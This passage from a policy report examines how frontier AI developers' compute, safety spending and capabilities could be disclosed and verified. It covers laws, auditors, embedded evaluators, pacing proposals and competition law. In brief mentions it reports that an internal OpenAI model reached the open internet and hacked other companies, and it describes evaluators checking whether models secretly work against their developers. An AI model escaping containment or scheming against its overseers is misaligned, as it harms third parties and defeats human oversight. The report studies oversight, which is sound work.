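| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks; a report with each new model | Risk summaries for internal use; incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety frameworks | Incident reports |
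| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Nothing directly | Training plans, test results, security measures, large clusters |

The compute thresholds are almost no help in ranking the leading developers. A site with 676,000 H100e, as in the earlier worked example, would pass the EU's threshold in about ten hours and California's in about four days. DeepSeek's V3 model, at roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below both.

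Neither the EU's law nor California's requires developers to publish how much compute they have or what they spend on safety. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. California counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured.

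In November 2026 a panel convened by California's governor recommended closing some of these gaps. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists the panel's proposals, which include cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours and making developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The compute figure would be directly relevant to forecasting how soon the next capabilities will arrive, and no current rule covers it. It would also be hard to define, because the use of AI in AI development ranges from a researcher asking a model to fix a bug to a company letting a thousand agents design experiments overnight.

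### Why a developer might report a wrong figure

A developer may exaggerate its compute to attract investors, staff or customers, or to discourage rivals. It may understate its compute to stay below a legal threshold, to avoid making rivals hurry, or to avoid adding to public worry about AI. A company can have both kinds of motive at the same time, so readers can't apply a standard correction to its figures.

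Outsiders can compare what a company tells different audiences. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. But Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could lead to legal penalties. So the delay was probably real, though outsiders can't check its length.

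California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, about as much as Anthropic's revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer that supplies misleading information up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its recent rate of revenue.

A company can slant a written risk assessment more easily than a count of chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real" if they have to.

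### How to check a figure

Analysts can use satellite images to detect a large lie about a data centre's power, but not a small one. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If a developer had a 500 MW site, an analyst could not disprove a reported figure of 400 MW but would easily see that 200 MW was wrong.

Auditors can get a more accurate count by checking a company's figures against other companies' records. If a chip maker's records show that it delivered 500,000 chips, and the buyer can account for only 470,000 in its data centres and warehouses, the auditor can ask about the other 30,000. Auditors can also check electricity bills, because chips that are training a model draw far more power than idle ones. Chips used through cloud contracts are harder to count because a developer may rent them through several intermediaries.

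Neither method shows what the chips were doing. IFP describes several techniques that might:

- Meters in a data centre could record power use and other limited signals, from which inspectors would infer the type of work.
- Secure hardware in the chips could confirm particular claims about how a company used them.
- Inspectors could repeat a small random sample of the computing jobs and compare the results with those the company reported.
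- A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the company had kept to an agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small sample of jobs. If a company has misdescribed 1 per cent of its jobs, a random sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one misdescribed job, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. But inspectors can draw the sample only from data centres they know about. Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s escaped inspection for this reason.

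To cover undeclared data centres, IFP proposes that American intelligence agencies track where foreign competitors keep their chips, much as they already track nuclear material (recommendation 12). They would use satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications and supply-chain records. IFP also proposes that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau track sales of American chips (recommendation 18). Together these might produce a fairly complete count, but the government would find it hard to publish because it would show rivals how much American intelligence can see. The same concern kept Eisenhower from using his U-2 photographs.

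None of the four techniques is mature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on verifying AI compute. It proposes prize competitions in which teams sign mock agreements and win money if they cheat without being caught. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the competitions, and philanthropists would provide most of the funding. A treaty or law that needs this kind of evidence within the next year or two would probably have to rely on auditors and inspectors instead.

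### Proposals to measure and publish more

Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal would place the smallest burden on developers. Governments would hire people to test AI systems already in use, track progress through research papers and benchmarks, and judge how mature particular technologies are, starting with small pilot projects. Companies would have little chance to distort the figures because officials would produce them, but officials would still miss unreleased models.

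At the other extreme, one proposal would require every laboratory to publish audited daily figures for its compute spending, with training and running models listed separately. Its supporters assume that the first company to build AGI will secretly use as much compute as it can to secure its lead. A sudden rise in reported spending would then alert competitors and the public. Supporters also argue that auditors can agree much more easily on what a company spent than on how dangerous a model is. They would deter fraud with criminal penalties for executives.

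Daily figures would produce false alarms. Suppose each company's spending normally varies by about 10 per cent from day to day. If the variation followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce two or three rises of at least 30 per cent a year across five companies, and product launches would add more. A weekly average would reduce the noise and still give an early warning.

A more basic problem is that the proposal relies on racing. Its supporters want competitors to see the alarm so that they can catch up and stop one company from dominating. That might prevent a monopoly on AGI, but it would make everyone else hurry at the most dangerous moment. Sending the daily figures to a regulator instead would keep the warning and remove much of this pressure, provided the regulator had the power to act.

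IFP's August 2026 report is more cautious about requiring disclosure. Its first recommendation is that companies voluntarily publish how they divide their compute among pretraining, later training, experiments and customers. They would also publish how much research they delegate to AI, how often people have to step in, and how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones. These figures would fill most of the gaps left by compute estimates and benchmarks. IFP considers the commercial risk manageable because the leading companies in both China and the United States probably already understand the underlying science.

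That last claim is doubtful for the most recent methods, given what Anthropic cut from METR's report. IFP accepts that companies may need to withhold some breakthroughs. But without a legal duty to publish, each company can decide what counts as such a breakthrough, and companies that are doing badly can publish nothing.

IFP would limit legal reporting duties to information about risk (recommendation 2), and it supports parts of several bills in Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would publish how they decide whether to use a new model internally. They would also send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that showed, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up AI research.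 A third bill would protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell officials that a company's summary is incomplete.

### Reports for pacing

In a July 2026 letter quoted by IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not specify a speed limit or any figures for companies to report. IFP suggests setting thresholds in advance. A company that crossed one would move its compute and staff from automated research to safety work or serving customers. To verify the move, officials would need to see how the company divided its compute before and after.

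*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the pace of AI and, finally, try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a reporting law that Anthropic had already outlined in June. The law would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would require them to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. The research spending threshold is useful because it could cover a company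 with an advanced internal model and few customers, which would escape the fuller duties of California's law.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), asks for legislation with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
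- Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels until their safety and security had improved to match.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the first three but would limit the compute that companies use for research instead of relying on capability thresholds. The two approaches need different data. A compute limit requires an accurate count of chips and a way to separate research from serving customers. A capability threshold requires tests that a model cannot cheat on and agreement about how much safety is enough. Compute is easier to audit, but a fixed limit becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. (OpenAI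 has suggested a third option, limits based partly on log-perplexity.)

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has modelled the effect of the waiting period. If every improvement to a model from January 2027 triggered a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI able to automate all AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If that wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

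A waiting period may be the hardest of these rules to check from outside. An inspector can count chips, but enforcing a wait requires someone to read the records of what a model did and decide whether each task was capability research or safety work. Some tasks, such as improving how well a model follows instructions, could reasonably count as either. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

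Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that people cannot control. Enforcing such a ban would still require much of the same monitoring to detect violations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see unreleased models, training records and day-to-day decisions that published figures don't cover. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He writes in his second essay that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

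On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

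What evaluators can publish depends heavily on their contract. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that evidence was missing, which most company reports do not reveal.

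Critics say this falls well short of an employee's access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale. She says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

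Evaluators also have a reason to avoid offending a company, since it can decline to invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The governor's panel suggested that state officials should assign auditors to companies, and that the state should license auditors and be able to revoke their licences. California has already passed two laws that could support this. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes them as a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

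The most useful thing an embedded evaluator could publish for a competitor might be a short statement such as "Anthropic planned to start pretraining in November and had not started by 15 December." This would confirm a delay without revealing any method. Evaluators would need permission to publish such facts on a fixed schedule, because a company that chose the timing could announce its delays and keep quiet about its accelerations.

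### Trading technology for restraint

All these schemes assume that developers keep competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines when a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing some of its discoveries. The idea draws on the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Cash often fails to keep a laggard out of the race, though it would be simpler than sharing knowledge. If the laggard expects to gain 12 by racing, the leader might offer it 4 a year to stay out. But after two years the laggard could no longer catch up, so the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the offer, because two payments of 4 are worth less than 12. Paying everything at once doesn't work either, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the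 race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep it.

The size of the capability gap determines whether the bargain is possible. If the immediate benefits of AI research are small, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded to give up. If those benefits are larger and being first to transformative AI matters a great deal, the gap must be large enough to give the laggard a reason to give up, but small enough that the laggard still threatens the leader, which otherwise has little reason to share. Accurate capability data would therefore help governments judge whether a deal was worth attempting, while a wrong estimate could lead a government to reject a deal that would have worked.

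Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if neither side can perfectly check the other. For example, a leader can hide a discovery from the laggard, but often only by not selling products that use it. This argument has weakened since 2022, because AI companies can now profit from a secret model by using it for their own research. In the draft, Stafford and Trager also leave open how to measure the research the leader owes. They suggest handing over everything up to a certain date or agreeing on a schedule of milestones.

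The United States and China are a long way from such a trade. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomes the channel but also wants to keep American export controls on chips, which work by widening the gap. IFP would use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Incident reports do not show either government how many chips the other has or what it is training.

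### Competition law

Rivals could exchange figures directly rather than through a regulator, but competition law restricts this. Two companies that knew each other's plans for new data centres could both build less and charge more. In 1921 the US Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who had swapped detailed reports on their sales, production and stocks. In 1925 it allowed makers of maple flooring to share averages and statistics about past business. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, exchanging information on current and future production capacity can be illegal whatever the effects.

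Until 2023 American authorities also described a relatively safe way to pool data. A third party had to collect the figures, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, and none could account for more than a quarter of any total. On Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, OpenAI had 28 per cent of the combined compute of the five developers it lists, and Google DeepMind had 26 per cent. A total for those five would have broken the one-quarter limit, even if it were old and anonymous. Now that the authorities have withdrawn this guidance, companies have to judge the risk for themselves.

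Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that companies will avoid joint safety testing and information sharing for fear of a competition-law investigation, even when cooperation would clearly help. A pause is legally riskier, because any agreement to develop more slowly restricts competition, and companies would verify a pause with the same data that a cartel needs to catch members who cheat. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent it.

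The law is much less of an obstacle if the government requires companies to report. *Coordinated Pausing* compares four ways of getting developers to pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities. They could do so voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another beforehand, hire a common auditor, or obey a legal requirement. Developers that pause or report their capacity to a regulator because a statute requires it are not making an agreement with their competitors. Amodei also expects some kinds of coordination to need government support. Reporting to officials, who decide what to pass on, is therefore legally safer than exchanging figures directly, and it is less useful to a company looking for an advantage.

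### Publishing safety spending

Developers could publish the share of their compute, staff or budget that goes to safety work, which public compute figures do not show. If they all did, a careful company might worry less that it was the only one.

The size of a compute pledge depends on which total the percentage refers to, as OpenAI's statements show. In July 2023 the company promised a new research team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then. A year later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources for safety, after a former safety researcher, Jan Leike, had claimed that OpenAI had not kept its commitment. OpenAI had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. Twenty per cent of the first figure is 0.04 GW, which is about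 2 per cent of the second.

It is also unclear which work to count. Consider a developer that spends 5 per cent of its research budget on studying how to keep AI under control, 5 per cent on protecting its models from theft, 10 per cent on testing, and 10 per cent on training models to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions. It could honestly report either 5 per cent or 30 per cent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models safer and also easier to sell, so a company could raise its figure by starting to count it, without changing its work. Once investors or regulators began comparing the percentages, most companies would probably choose the wider definition.

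Counting people has similar problems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. An auditor could confirm that these people changed teams, but would find it harder to establish whether their new work makes the models safer. Some of that work would also have happened anyway, because customers want secure and reliable models too.

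With a common definition of safety spending, accountants could check the figures as they check spending on research and development. Regulators might require separate lines for testing, security and alignment research, and ask companies to report work with two purposes on its own line. The figures still wouldn't show how cautious a developer is, since it can spend a fifth of its budget on safety and release a model the day its training ends.

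Dates would probably do more to ease a rival's fear of being overtaken. Suppose an evaluator certified how many days passed between the end of each model's training and the company's first internal use of it, and published the figures a year later. A record of waiting 60 days would give a company's competitors some reason to think they could wait too. Publishing a year late would keep rivals from learning about unreleased models, but it would also mean that a company could stop waiting without its rivals finding out for up to a year. If the figures showed that a company never waited, its competitors might become less careful, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts for developers that face a careless rival.

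### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Recipient | Delay | Check | Uncertainty reduced | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government measurement of AI systems | Governments, and the public if they choose | Weeks to months | Officials run their own tests | Capability and danger of released models | Officials miss unreleased models |
| Daily compute spending | Everyone | About a day | Auditors, with criminal penalties | Rivals' strength and activity | False alarms, and rivals hurry to catch up |
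| Voluntary figures on automated research | Everyone | Companies decide | None required | Nearness of next capabilities | Companies publish selectively or reveal useful methods |
| Federal reports on internal models | Commerce Department; the public sees frameworks | 72 hours for incidents, longer for risk summaries | Officials and whistleblowers | Danger of unreleased models | Vague summaries |
| Intelligence on foreign chips and records of chip sales | US government | Continuous | Satellites, intercepts and supply-chain records | Foreign rivals' compute | The government cannot show its evidence |
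| Compute used to automate AI research (California) | Not settled | Not settled | Possibly state-assigned auditors | Nearness of next capabilities | Companies define automation differently |
| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | Regulator and evaluators | Continuous | Records of what each model did | Rivals' speed | Companies relabel capability research as safety work |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators first, the public later | Months | Direct access to models, records and staff | Rivals' care and unreleased capabilities | Evaluators depend on the company's goodwill |
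| Technology sharing in return for restraint | The laggard | An agreed schedule | Each side watches the other, imperfectly | Whether a rival will race | The laggard catches up and then races |
| Safety spending | Everyone | Quarterly or yearly | Accountants, with a common definition | Rivals' care | Companies relabel ordinary work as safety |
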